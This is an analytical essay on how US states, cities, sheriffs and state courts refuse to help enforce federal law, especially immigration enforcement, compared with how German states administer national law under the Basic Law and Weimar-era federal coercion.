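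New Jersey had lost a similar dispute in 2025 over a law that banned the state, its local governments and private companies from making contracts to detain people for immigration violations. The appeals court ruled for CoreCivic, a private prison company, because the state had gone beyond its own jails and stopped a company from selling the federal government a service it needed. King County, Washington, lost in 2024 after it tried to keep deportation flights out of its airport. The county owned the airport, but its order worked through the private firms that serviced the planes.

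Ownership may not protect every refusal. Castner's second reason for upholding Sherrill's order was that it did little to disrupt federal work. Agents could still make arrests near state courthouses, in their public areas, and anywhere in federal, county and municipal courthouses. A state that shut agents out of every public building in its territory could still argue from ownership, but it could no longer argue that the disruption was small.

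Laws about federal agents' own conduct have fared much worse. California banned masks for federal agents and local police but not for some state officers, and in February 2026 a judge blocked the ban as discriminatory. A second California law, which did not single out federal agents, required officers out of uniform to show identification. The same judge upheld it, but in April an appeals court blocked its enforcement against federal agents because a state may not directly regulate federal work. Courts have also blocked rules on masks and identification in Virginia and Philadelphia, according to *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, a case list from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, which supports immigrants' rights.

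It can be hard to tell whether a state law only refuses to help federal agents or interferes with them, as laws on courthouse arrests show. New York restricts civil immigration arrests at and near its courthouses. A judge upheld this in November 2025, holding that Washington cannot force states to cooperate with such arrests (Associated Press, *Judge tosses DoJ lawsuit challenging a New York law barring immigration agents*, 2025). Illinois bans them within 1,000 feet of a courthouse and lets people sue federal agents for damages. In August 2026 a judge allowed the federal challenge to the Illinois law to proceed, without yet deciding whether the law is valid. The Illinois ban is harder to defend as a refusal to help, because an agent who arrests someone on a pavement 900 feet from a courthouse needs nothing from the state.

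Several states issue undercover licence plates that hide who owns a vehicle, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them stopped giving these plates to federal immigration agencies. Although this looks like a plain refusal of a service, the Justice Department says that Oregon still gives the plates to state and local police, who use them for much the same purpose as federal agents do. The department can therefore compare how the state treats federal agents with how it treats state and local police, a comparison it lacked in New Jersey. This may strengthen its suits against Oregon, Washington, Maine and Massachusetts.

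The docket accompanying *United States v. New Jersey* (Krumins and Abufarha, 2026) listed no appeal from Castner's decision by 26 September. An appeal filed in August concerned a different case, against Newark, Jersey City, Paterson and Hoboken (DiFilippo, 2026, *Trump appeals loss in case against NJ sanctuary cities*). The judge in that case dismissed it without ruling on whether the cities' policies were legal. Her reason was that a statewide directive already barred local police from most of the cooperation that the cities' policies barred, so striking down those policies would have gained the federal government nothing.

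### Why state judges have less room to refuse

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme and binds "the Judges in every State" to it. The clause does not mention sheriffs or governors, although they too swear to support the Constitution. Congress can therefore require state courts to do work that it could not require of a state agency.

The main case on this is *Testa v. Katt* (1947). During the Second World War, Congress capped the prices of many goods and let buyers sue sellers who overcharged them. A Rhode Island man named Testa sued a dealer named Katt, who had sold him a car for $210 over the cap. The state's highest court refused to enforce his claim, on the ground that one government need not enforce another's penalties. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Rhode Island's courts heard similar claims under state law, so they could not refuse this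 one just because it was federal.

Scalia had to deal with *Testa* in *Printz*, because the early Congresses had given state judges many federal tasks, such as handling applications for citizenship. He answered that judges routinely apply other governments' laws, for instance when a contract signed in one state leads to a lawsuit in another. The framers had also left it to Congress whether to create any federal courts below the Supreme Court, and without them state courts would have had to hear almost every federal case first. Stevens thought the distinction between judges and other state officers was artificial, since some of those early tasks were closer to clerical work than to judging. He had a point, but the text of the Supremacy Clause supports Scalia.

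State judges have the final say on what their own state's law means. If a state court's decision rests entirely on state law, and that law violates no federal rule, the US Supreme Court cannot review it. Massachusetts's highest court used this power in 2003 to hold that the state constitution gave same-sex couples a right to marry, twelve years before the US Supreme Court found the same right in the federal Constitution.

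In 2017 the same court ruled that Massachusetts law gave officers no power to hold someone solely on an immigration detainer. The decision still protects cities there. The Justice Department sued Boston over its refusal to honour detainers, but a federal judge dismissed the case in May 2026, partly because Boston's police would have had to refuse them even without the city's own rule. The government has appealed.

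A state constitution can add to a person's federal rights but cannot take any away. Under its state constitution, for example, a state court can require police to get a warrant for a search that the federal Constitution would allow without one, but it cannot let police skip a warrant that the federal Constitution requires.

### Four state courts that resisted

Wisconsin's judges went further than any others. In March 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail and freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped slavery in Missouri and later reached Canada. Federal officers took Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor, into custody over the rescue. The state's supreme court freed him twice, the second time after a federal jury convicted him. When the US Supreme Court asked for the record of the case, the Wisconsin court told its clerk not to send it.

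The US Supreme Court used a copy of the record instead and ruled unanimously against Wisconsin in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859). Taney wrote that no state judge could free a person held under federal authority, because federal law would otherwise mean something different in every state. Wisconsin's voters had meanwhile elected Booth's lawyer to the state court. He recused himself, the other two judges disagreed about whether to record the federal decision, and the court never recorded it. Federal officers still arrested Booth again in 1860, and when a crowd freed him again, the officers recaptured him. President James Buchanan released him the following year by remitting his fine.

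Taney was defending slavery, but a century later the Court cited his decision against Arkansas officials who resisted school desegregation.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that governments may not ban corporations from spending their own money to support or oppose candidates. Montana had banned such spending since 1912, when copper companies dominated its politics. In December 2011 the Montana Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to two, arguing that Montana's history of corruption gave the state a stronger reason for a ban than the federal government had offered in *Citizens United*.

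One of the dissenters, Justice James Nelson, thought *Citizens United* was badly wrong but said that his court had to follow it. In June 2012 the US Supreme Court reversed the Montana decision by five votes to four, in a short unsigned opinion without oral argument. Montana's judges could not have saved the ban by citing the state constitution, because the companies were claiming a federal right to free speech. The Montana court had presented its ruling as an application of *Citizens United*, so this was a milder form of resistance than Wisconsin's. Four US Supreme Court justices also wanted to reconsider or limit the precedent. But the ban survived for less than six months after the Montana ruling, and the US Supreme Court had suspended it for part of that time.

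In January 2015 a federal judge struck down Alabama's ban on same-sex marriage. The state's chief justice, Roy Moore, ordered probate judges, the elected county officials who issued marriage licences, not to give them to same-sex couples. When the ruling took effect in February, most counties at first turned same-sex couples away. In March the Alabama Supreme Court ordered all counties to follow the state's ban.

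The US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. But in January 2016 Moore told the probate judges that the Alabama court's order was still in force and that they had a duty to obey it. He argued that the Supreme Court's ruling directly bound only the four states that were parties to the case. A judgment does normally bind only the parties, but state courts have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, and a federal judge had by then issued an order covering every probate judge in Alabama.

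In September 2016 Alabama's Court of the Judiciary, the state body that disciplines judges, suspended Moore without pay for the rest of his term. Few probate judges had followed his January order. Several resisted more quietly and for longer by refusing to issue marriage licences to anyone, which avoided discrimination but left couples to drive to another county. In 2019 the legislature abolished licences and had couples file a form that the judges only record.

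The Hawaii case began in 2017, when police on Maui found Christopher Wilson with a loaded pistol and no licence to carry it. In 2022, while his case was pending, the US Supreme Court held in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that people have a right to carry handguns in public for self-defence. A trial judge dismissed the charges against Wilson, but the Hawaii Supreme Court unanimously restored them in February 2024. It held that the Hawaii constitution protects no individual right to carry a gun in public, although its provision on arms is almost identical to the Second Amendment. It also criticised *Bruen* at length and invoked the "spirit of Aloha".

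The part of the ruling that drew the most attention had the least legal effect. If the Second Amendment protected what Wilson did, Hawaii could not have punished him, whatever its own constitution said. The prosecution could continue only because the court also rejected his federal defence. It reasoned that states may require licences and that Wilson, who had never applied for one, could not challenge the rules for getting one. In December 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the Hawaii court but agreed that it was too early to take the case because Wilson had not yet been tried.

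None of these courts permanently took away a federal right or freed a federal prisoner by defying Washington. The Massachusetts rulings on marriage and detainers accomplished far more without defying it.

### Limits of the rule

The rule against commandeering depends on federal judges, who made it and can narrow it. The Supreme Court decided *Printz* by a single vote. Trial judges have dismissed most of the federal suits over refusals to help with immigration enforcement, but appeals are pending in six regional federal appeals courts, according to ILRC. A Supreme Court ruling in any of these cases could change the law for every state.

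States also need the federal government to obey court orders. In September 2025 a court barred the Federal Emergency Management Agency from making disaster money depend on help with immigration enforcement. The government put the same conditions into new grants anyway, and the states had to go back to court to enforce the order. A refusal to help is easier to protect because the state already has what the federal government wants. Sherrill's order stayed in force throughout the lawsuit, so New Jersey benefited from delay.

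The rule gives much less protection to officials whom the federal government threatens personally. *Agonistic Federalism*, a *Texas Law Review* article on the new hostility between Washington and the states, describes arrests of local officials and warnings of criminal charges against those who oppose federal immigration policy. A sheriff who only declines a request has a good defence, but may still have to hire a lawyer and face a grand jury.

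The protection also belongs to the state, so a local official who disagrees with the state cannot always claim it. New Jersey's statewide directive restricts how local police cooperate with federal immigration enforcement, and it binds even sheriffs who want to cooperate. Two counties and a sheriff challenged it in court, citing federal laws that bar states from stopping their officials from sharing immigration information. They lost in 2021 because, under *Murphy*, a federal law can override a state's rules only if it regulates private people, and these laws regulate governments.

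*Printz* left it unclear how far the rule protects information. The Court expressly did not decide whether Congress may require states to hand over information, as Congress already did for missing children. Three years later, in *Reno v. Condon*, it unanimously upheld a federal law that limits how states may sell or share drivers' personal data. That law also applied to private companies and did not make states collect or surrender anything, so the ruling settled only part of the question. Many cities avoid the unsettled part by writing an exception for immigration status into their policies. The law protects a sheriff's labour more firmly than the sheriff's files, and Washington can also get the files from someone else more easily than the labour.

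## Withholding police, jails and staff: immigration enforcement and sheriffs

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people from inside the country, depends heavily on local jails. For most of the past decade, 70 to 75 per cent of its arrests away from the border took place in jails and prisons, according to ILRC's *State Map on Immigration Enforcement* (2026). One or two officers can collect a prisoner in an hour, while finding the same person at home may take a team several days. Markwayne Mullin, now the homeland security secretary, told Congress in March 2026 that he would love to see ICE become "a transport more than the front line" (NPR's *After the Minnesota surge, ICE is moving to a quieter enforcement approach* (2026)). A sheriff who closes the jail to ICE therefore withholds access that the agency badly wants.

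### From a traffic stop to a deportation

Suppose a county deputy stops a man who is in the country unlawfully and has no driving licence. If the deputy arrests him, the jail takes his fingerprints, which go automatically to the FBI and then to immigration databases. If the deputy writes a ticket and lets him go, ICE will probably never hear about the stop. A city can therefore prevent many deportations, without mentioning immigration, by telling its police to write tickets for minor offences.

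When the fingerprints match an immigration record, a federal support centre alerts ICE officers (American Immigration Council, 2010). They can then send the jail a detainer, requesting notice of the man's release as well as the 48-hour hold. By then a judge may have granted him bail, or prosecutors may have dropped the charge, so the extra hold amounts to a new arrest. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that Clackamas County, Oregon, had violated a woman's constitutional rights by holding her on a detainer alone. Many sheriffs stopped honouring detainers soon afterwards, some mainly to avoid paying damages.

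A jail that refuses to hold someone for ICE can still tell the agency when that person will be released, so that officers can wait outside. Many states that limit cooperation forbid jails to give ICE release dates in most cases, although they publish those dates online.

ICE also wants access to jails so that its officers can question and arrest prisoners there. Illinois forbids local police to give immigration agents access to a prisoner, even by telephone. New Jersey ended formal agreements with ICE in 2019, but some of its sheriffs kept letting agents in. One of them, James Gannon of Morris County, had said in 2017 that he saw no need for a formal agreement because agents came to his jail every other day. In mid-2025, ICE's arrest rate in New Jersey's jails was more than five times the rate in Illinois, according to *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments* (Kang-Brown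 and Nam-Sonenstein, 2025).

Once ICE has the man, it usually detains him while an immigration court, which belongs to the Justice Department, decides whether to deport him. The county has no say in that decision, but it may still hold him in its jail, because many sheriffs rent beds to ICE. New York banned such contracts in 2026.

People call almost any of these limits a "sanctuary" policy, which makes most of them sound more sweeping than they are. The New York Times' *Trump blasts ‘sanctuary’ states, but many still aid deportations* (2026) reviewed 18 states the Trump administration had singled out. All of them hand over prisoners when federal agents bring a criminal warrant signed by a judge, and most make exceptions to their limits for serious crimes. Since 2019, California's prisons have transferred nearly 13,000 people convicted of murder, sexual assault and other grave crimes. In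 12 of the 18 states, ICE's monthly arrests of people already in custody have more than doubled since the last year of the Biden administration.

### Local officers who work for ICE

A county can also do part of ICE's work itself. Section 287(g), which Congress added to immigration law in 1996, lets ICE train and deputise state and local officers. In two versions, these officers work inside jails, where they question prisoners about their immigration status or serve ICE's own warrants. In the third, the task force model, officers on patrol can ask drivers about their status and detain them for ICE. The federal government dropped this version in 2012, after the Justice Department found racial profiling in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona. The Trump administration revived it in January 2025. In Florida, a driver without a licence may now go straight from the roadside to ICE without passing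 through a local jail or appearing before a judge, so no jailer can refuse a detainer.

The advocacy group FWD.us (2026) counted 135 agreements of all kinds in January 2025 and 1,372 a year later. By 1 October 2026 more than 1,850 agencies had joined the task force model alone. *Force Multiplied*, a later report for the same group (Silveira and Rose, 2026), estimates that ICE has deputised about 29,000 state and local officers, compared with the 11,600 deportation officers it employs itself.

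The comparison exaggerates what ICE has gained, because most deputised officers spend most of their time on ordinary police work. They are also only about one in 25 of the country's state and local police. ICE probably gets more from the rest, who have signed no agreement with it but send it fingerprints whenever they book someone into a jail.

Money explains much of the growth. The 1996 law lets local officers do this work at their own government's expense, and ICE used to pay only for training and computer equipment. In September 2025, as sign-ups slowed, it offered to cover each trained officer's full salary and benefits, plus bonuses based partly on arrests. It has since announced a stipend of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer. That is a lot of money for a small town, and four in five agencies in the task force model serve places with fewer than 50,000 people. The Independent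 reported that none of the police departments in the ten largest US cities had signed an agreement by early 2026.

Butler County, Ohio, had no agreement with ICE in 2024. Its sheriff, Richard Jones, now has 44 ICE-trained deputies, about a quarter of his law enforcement staff, according to The Marshall Project's *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* (2026). ICE arrests in Hamilton, the county seat, more than quadrupled in a year, and nearly all were made under the agreements. Jones expects the arrangement to bring in $20 million this year.

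The programme also affects towns that stay out of it. In Butler County, police from other departments call Jones's deputies to their own stops. *Sheriffs, State Troopers, and the Spillover Effects of Immigration Policing*, a study of 18 million traffic stops, found that earlier agreements also changed how nearby non-signatory agencies treated drivers.

### What happened when counties refused detainers

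David Hausman, then a researcher at Stanford, studied 369,388 deportations between 2008 and 2015 that began with a local arrest. He defined sanctuary policies as bans on holding people for ICE past their release date. Of the 296 large counties he looked at, 140 came under such policies at different times between 2010 and 2015, by choice or because of a state law. He compared these counties with the others before and after the policies began. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it more likely that the policies caused the later difference.

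Deportations after a local arrest fell by a third in the sanctuary counties, and by half among people with no criminal convictions, according to a summary from the Immigration Policy Lab (2020), with which Hausman was affiliated. Deportations of people convicted of violent crimes did not measurably change, partly because many counties excluded them from their sanctuary policies. Violent offenders are also more likely to serve time in state prisons, where ICE can easily find them.

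The lab's own figures suggest that most of the people the policies spared had convictions, although the lab says most did not. Hausman estimated that the policies prevented about 22,300 deportations from 2013 to 2015, and only about 3,300 of those people had never been convicted of a crime. Most of the rest had presumably committed lesser offences. The study probably also overstates the effect on total deportations, since ICE could arrest some of the released people later at home or at work.

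Hausman found no effect on crime in the 224 counties with good monthly data, and no sign that police solved more crimes. These results count against opponents' expectation that the policies would increase crime, and against some supporters' expectation that immigrants would help the police more. Individual disasters can still happen when there is no average effect. In 2015 San Francisco released a man whom ICE had asked it to hold, and less than three months later a shot from a gun he was holding killed Kate Steinle. A jury acquitted him of murder.

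### Arrests in 2025 and 2026

Hausman's data end under President Obama, whose administration had told ICE to focus on serious criminals. In May 2025 the White House demanded 3,000 arrests a day and sent agents into streets and workplaces. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein of the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, sorted ICE's arrest records by state and place. They found that ICE made 48 per cent of its arrests from 21 May to 15 October 2025 in local jails and other lock-ups. The table gives ICE's arrest rates for that period, per 100,000 residents and adjusted to four months.

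| State | Policy in 2025 | Jails and lock-ups | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | requires help | 39.1 | 19.1 | 58.2 |
| Alabama | requires help | 29.0 | 9.1 | 38.0 |
| North Carolina | requires help | 11.7 | 5.7 | 17.4 |
| New Jersey | no formal agreements, but some jails let agents in | 20.0 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Massachusetts | state court bars holds | 3.4 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| New York | limits help | 2.8 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
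| Illinois | bars most help | 3.7 | 17.3 | 21.0 |
| Oregon | bars most help | 1.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

Arrests in jails follow state policy closely, but total arrests do not. ICE arrested a smaller share of people in North Carolina than in Illinois, and its rate outside jails in Massachusetts was twice Florida's. In Massachusetts, at least, ICE seems to have made up for its lack of access to jails by arresting people on the street. Some of the differences also reflect how many immigrants live in each state.

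Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein argue that arrests jumped much less in states that resisted than in states that cooperated. Comparing Oregon with Texas, where the rate rose from 58 to 110 per 100,000, supports this. But New York's rate rose by 17 over the same months and Tennessee's by only 14, although Tennessee requires its police to help.

Stateline's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE* makes a fairer comparison because it measures arrests against the number of noncitizens in each state. From January 2025 to 10 March 2026, Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, which all have strict limits on cooperation with ICE, had the lowest rates of arrest in jails. Wyoming, West Virginia, Mississippi, Alabama and New Mexico had the highest rates of arrest overall. New Mexico is unusual among these states because it has laws against most cooperation.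 Its ethics commission sued the state corrections department in July 2026 for allegedly breaking them.

Administration officials said states that opened their jails would see fewer raids. Tom Homan, the president's "border czar", promised to "flood the zone" in sanctuary cities, and in early 2026 he offered to send agents elsewhere if local governments cooperated. But seven of the ten states with the highest rates of street arrests were cooperative ones, although Florida, also cooperative, had a low rate, about the same as Washington state's. Prison Policy Initiative's *Cooperation with ICE doesn’t stop community arrests* (2026) found mass arrests at homes and workplaces in both cooperative and uncooperative states, though states that refused detainers had fewer arrests overall.

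ICE arrests rose again in the summer of 2026. The agency made nearly 50,000 arrests in July, more than half of them in Texas, Florida, California and Georgia, according to News From The States' *ICE arrests in Minnesota return to pre-surge levels while soaring nationwide* (2026). California's place among the four shows that refusing to help ICE has limited effect. A large immigrant population attracts agents whether or not the jails help, and ICE now has more agents to send because it used new money from Congress to more than double its staff.

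Even so, replacing local help takes many federal agents. About 3,000 worked in Minnesota at the height of the federal deployment there last winter. An opponent of immigration detention told an interviewer, whom The New Republic quoted, that they made fewer than half as many arrests as ICE's Miami office over the same period. Florida has far more immigrants than Minnesota, so local help can explain only part of the gap.

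### The sheriff's position

In most of the country, the sheriff decides whether a jail helps ICE. Voters elect sheriffs in 3,083 counties across 46 states, and sheriffs run most local jails. County boards set sheriffs' budgets but usually cannot fire them. When the board of San Mateo County, California, wanted to remove Sheriff Christina Corpus over alleged misconduct, it first had to ask voters to change the county charter. They agreed in March 2025, but she did not lose her job until October.

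County voters rarely remove sheriffs either. In the races collected for *How Partisan Is Local Law Enforcement?* (Thompson 2020), the typical winner took 78 per cent of the vote, and nearly half of the winners had no opponent.

States are a more serious threat to sheriffs who refuse to help with immigration enforcement. Texas, Tennessee and Iowa require sheriffs to honour detainers, and Florida makes them sign agreements with ICE, according to Kiowa County Press' *States are telling sheriffs whether they can — or can’t — work with ICE*. In Texas, a sheriff who refuses commits a crime and can be removed from office. In North Carolina, Garry McFadden was elected sheriff of the county around Charlotte in 2018 after promising to leave the 287(g) programme, and he left it as soon as he took office. Six years later, the legislature required every sheriff in the state to honour detainers.

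Thompson used more than 3,200 partisan elections between 2003 and 2016 to test whether Democratic sheriffs refused detainer requests far more often than Republican ones where states left them the choice. Counties that elect Democrats differ in many ways from those that elect Republicans, so he concentrated on close races. A county where the Democrat won by a few votes should closely resemble one where the Republican did. He then compared the share of requests that ended with ICE taking custody of the prisoner under Democratic and Republican sheriffs.

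Democratic and Republican sheriffs complied with ICE requests at nearly the same rate. Thompson's estimates of the difference are mostly within a few percentage points of zero, though his preferred estimate doesn't rule out a gap of about ten points. ICE sent about the same number of requests to sheriffs of each party, which suggests it didn't mask a larger gap by sending fewer to Democrats who were likely to refuse.

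Thompson tentatively attributes the similarity to the job attracting people who already think alike. More than 95 per cent of sheriffs have worked in law enforcement, and their views on immigration were closer together than the public's. Voters do not explain the similarity, because Democrats and Republicans in the same county disagreed sharply about immigration. Indifference to politics does not explain it either, because the sheriffs gave money to their own parties' candidates.

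State law made a much bigger difference than party. California banned holds for people accused of minor offences from 2014, and its sheriffs' compliance rate fell by 40 per cent in a year, while the rate elsewhere barely moved. So thousands of separately elected sheriffs may not act as separate checks, since those with the same training may make the same choice without anyone telling them to.

The detainer records are unreliable. TRAC's *Has Cooperation by State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies Improved ICE's Apprehension* found that ICE sometimes recorded a refusal when it had taken the person into custody. Thompson largely avoided this problem by measuring whether ICE took people into custody and ignoring the recorded reasons, but his measure also counts against a sheriff the cases where ICE failed to turn up.

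His findings may also be out of date. Zoorob's *Going National* describes how challengers in many sheriff elections since 2016 ran against President Trump's policies, often with outside money. McFadden was one of several who won in 2018 by promising to stop helping ICE. A close-election study of sheriffs who took office after 2016 could well find a wider gap between the parties.

### Guns, health orders and the "constitutional sheriff"

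Conservative sheriffs also refuse orders, mostly from their own states. In January 2023 Illinois banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and required existing owners to register theirs. Most of the state's 102 sheriffs announced that they would not check for registration or jail anyone whose only offence was breaking the new law. Governor J.B. Pritzker warned that sheriffs who did not do their jobs would lose them, but he did not remove any.

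During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sheriff Chad Bianco of Riverside County, California, refused to enforce the governor's stay-at-home order. In Los Angeles, Sheriff Alex Villanueva would not enforce the county's vaccine requirement on his own deputies. In response, the county board moved to give its personnel director the power to discipline the deputies.

Some of these sheriffs claim a right to refuse. Richard Mack, the Arizona sheriff who helped defeat the federal background checks in *Printz*, founded the Constitutional Sheriffs and Peace Officers Association in 2011. The association teaches that the sheriff is the highest authority in the county and may block state or federal laws he or she considers unconstitutional. The idea goes back to Posse Comitatus, a far-right movement of the 1970s whose leaders preached white supremacy.

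Mack's own case gives the doctrine almost no support. *Printz* allowed sheriffs to refuse to help run a federal programme, but it gave them no power to stop federal agents from running it or to decide which laws are valid in their county. The US Constitution does not mention sheriffs. State constitutions and laws create the office and define its duties, so a sheriff who defies a state gun law cannot rely on a rule that protects states from Congress.

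The doctrine is nonetheless popular among sheriffs. The political scientists Emily Farris and Mirya Holman surveyed sheriffs in 2021, and nearly half of the more than 500 who replied agreed that they had more authority in their county than the state or federal government. Only about one sheriff in six took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Some who agreed with the statement might also be unwilling to turn federal agents away.

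Sheriffs who hold this belief do not consistently oppose national power. Many of the conservative counties whose sheriffs reject gun laws have signed up to work for ICE. The Bulwark's *Your Sheriff Might Be Planning to Help ICE Conduct Mass Deportations* describes sheriffs as eager allies of the agency, after years of attention from Republican governors and the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. These sheriffs seem to care more about what an order requires than which government gave it.

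Sheriffs can refuse a good deal of enforcement without the doctrine, because no police force has enough officers to enforce every law and courts rarely order one to make a particular arrest. Refusing can have only a modest effect, though. Colorado's "red flag" law of 2019 lets judges temporarily take guns from people who seem dangerous, and 37 counties declared themselves sanctuaries from gun laws of this kind. The Associated Press found that these counties issued about a fifth fewer orders per resident than the rest of the state in the law's first two years. Relatives can ask a judge for an order without going through the sheriff, and some sheriffs who had denounced the law used it when they met someone they thought was about to shoot.

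## Germany: states that administer national law

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), obliges the states to carry out most federal law. Unlike American states, they have no general right to decline. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, makes most of the important laws, but Article 30 leaves government tasks to the sixteen states unless the constitution provides otherwise, and Article 83 applies the same rule to carrying out federal laws.

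State and municipal staff issue residence permits, inspect factories and collect income tax. The federal government has its own staff for a few tasks, such as customs, defence and border control. It employs about a tenth of Germany's public workers, while the states employ about half. Each state has its own police force under its interior minister.

Normally a state carries out a federal law in its own right, and the federal government may check only whether the state is acting legally. For a few subjects, including nuclear power, the state acts on federal commission, and a federal minister can give it binding instructions. In these cases, under Article 85 as translated in the Federal Ministry of Justice's *The Execution of Federal Laws and Administration*, the federal government may also judge whether the state's decisions are appropriate, demand documents and send commissioners to any office.

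State governments also vote on federal legislation in the Bundesrat, a chamber where each state has three to six of the 69 votes and must cast them as a block. Many laws that affect the states' administration or money need the Bundesrat's consent, so state governments help write rules they later have to apply. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argued that American states gain power by working for the federal government, and German states do far more of that kind of work.

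### How the states use their position

The most expensive example of delay is a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. Builders finished it in the mid-1980s at a cost of about seven billion marks, but the state government had turned against the project and withheld the last permits. In 1988 the federal environment minister ordered the state to drop plans for another safety review. The state sued, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that a state acting on federal commission has to follow an instruction even if it thinks the instruction is wrong.

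The reactor still had no operating permit in 1991, when the federal government gave up on it and blamed the state. It never produced electricity. The Chernobyl accident and rising costs had also weakened support for it, so the state's delay was probably not the only reason it failed.

States can also use the discretion that a law leaves them. When the Bundestag legalised the possession of small amounts of cannabis in 2024, Bavaria's government, which had opposed the change, promised to apply the law as restrictively as it could. States have more discretion over deportation, because their own officials and police carry it out. A state's interior ministry may suspend the deportation of a whole group of people, currently for up to three months. Thuringia did this in the winter of 2014 to 2015. Longer suspensions need the agreement of the federal interior ministry.

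The Bundesrat matters most when national opposition parties govern enough states. In November 2022, states with Christian Democrats in government withheld the votes that a welfare reform needed. The reform passed less than two weeks later, after the federal government agreed to stricter conditions for claimants. This was party politics as much as state resistance, since the Christian Democrats had also opposed the bill in the Bundestag.

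States differed more openly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The federal infection law left most restrictions to them, so Chancellor Angela Merkel and the sixteen state premiers negotiated common rules by video conference, but these agreements were not legally binding. In March 2021 they agreed on an "emergency brake", which would close shops and other places again in districts with more than 100 new cases a week per 100,000 residents. Brandenburg at first set its threshold at 200. In April, while cases were rising nationally, Saarland reopened cinemas, gyms and restaurant terraces to people with a negative test.

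The federal government had less need to bargain than this suggests. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog pointed out that the Bundestag could already make binding rules against infection, even for schools, but had not done so. In April 2021 the Bundestag wrote the emergency brake into federal law and added night-time curfews. Reiner Haseloff, then premier of Saxony-Anhalt, called it a low point for German federalism. The new law applied directly to residents, so a premier could no longer choose a different threshold, although state police still had to enforce the curfew.

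### The duty of loyalty

A German state that stalls in administering national law may also be breaking an unwritten rule. The Constitutional Court has held that the federation and the states owe each other loyalty, so each must consider the other's interests when using its own powers.

In 1958 several towns in Hesse planned advisory votes on whether the West German army should have nuclear weapons. Defence is a federal matter, and the federal government asked Hesse to stop the votes. Hesse refused, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it had broken its duty of loyalty to the federation. An American state would be very unlikely to lose such a case, because an advisory vote does not prevent the national government from doing anything.

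The duty also restrains the federal government. In 1961 the court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a national television company, partly because he had negotiated with friendly state governments and presented the others with the result. A federal minister must normally warn a state before giving it an instruction, according to the Bundestag research service's *Einzelfragen zu Art. 28 Abs. 3 und Art. 37 Abs. 2 Grundgesetz* (2024). The federal government has no general power to supervise the states, and it cannot bypass the states to supervise their towns.

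If a state still does not meet its duties, Article 37 allows the federal government to compel it to do so, a power known as Bundeszwang (federal coercion). No government has used this power since the Basic Law took effect in 1949, and the history of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, helps explain why.

### Saxony and Bavaria in 1923

The Weimar constitution let the president use the army to make a state meet its duties, without asking the other states first. *Der Bundeszwang in der bundesstaatlichen Ordnung des Grundgesetzes* (Bauer 2019) counts four uses of this power in less than fourteen years. The first two, in 1920, were against small states in Thuringia whose governments had taken part in revolutionary unrest.

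In October 1923 Saxony's Social Democratic premier, Erich Zeigner, brought Communists into his government while their party was preparing an armed uprising. The army commander in Saxony had already taken control of the state's police. On 29 October President Friedrich Ebert, also a Social Democrat, authorised the removal of Zeigner's government, and soldiers forced the ministers out of their offices. Within days Saxony had a new Social Democratic government without the Communists.

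Bavaria was defying Berlin at least as openly. Its right-wing government had given near-dictatorial powers to Gustav von Kahr. When the national government ordered the army commander in Bavaria to shut down the Nazi party's newspaper, he refused. Berlin dismissed him, but Kahr kept him in his post and had the commander's troops swear loyalty to Bavaria. Ebert took no similar action there, because the head of the army was unwilling to send soldiers to fight other soldiers.

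Bauer finds the same pattern in the German Confederation, the loose union of states that existed from 1815 to 1866. Coercion worked mainly against small and medium-sized members, and only when the powerful ones agreed. When the Confederation tried to coerce Prussia in 1866, Prussia won the war that followed and the Confederation broke up.

### Prussia on 20 July 1932

About three in five Germans lived in Prussia. No American governor has ever commanded a force comparable to that of its interior minister, the Social Democrat Carl Severing, who had 90,000 police when the whole German army had 100,000 men.

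But the Prussian government was weak. In the state election of April 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats. They would not work together, and no majority was possible without one of them, so Otto Braun's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. The national chancellor, Franz von Papen, wanted an authoritarian state and saw Prussia as an obstacle. In June his government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. On 17 July an SA march through Altona, then a Prussian city next to Hamburg, led to fighting in which 18 people died.

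President Paul von Hindenburg had already signed the decree Papen needed, three days before the deaths in Altona, and left the date blank. On the morning of 20 July Papen told three Prussian ministers that the state could no longer guarantee public order and that he was taking over as commissioner. Severing answered that he would yield only to force. That afternoon a police chief whom Papen had just appointed arrived with two officers, and Severing let them lead him out of his ministry. The army had meanwhile occupied the police headquarters in Berlin.

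The Social Democrats had decided four days earlier not to fight. They feared a civil war, which the police would probably have lost against an army with heavier weapons. Millions of people were out of work, so a general strike looked hopeless. The party also had an election coming on 31 July and thought it could win in court. Otto Klepper, a minister at the meeting, later wrote that Papen had seemed very unsure of himself, and that the order to the troops went out only once it was clear that Severing would not resist. Klepper may have been right about Papen, but resisting would still have been dangerous, because the loyalty of the 90,000 policemen to a caretaker government was uncertain.

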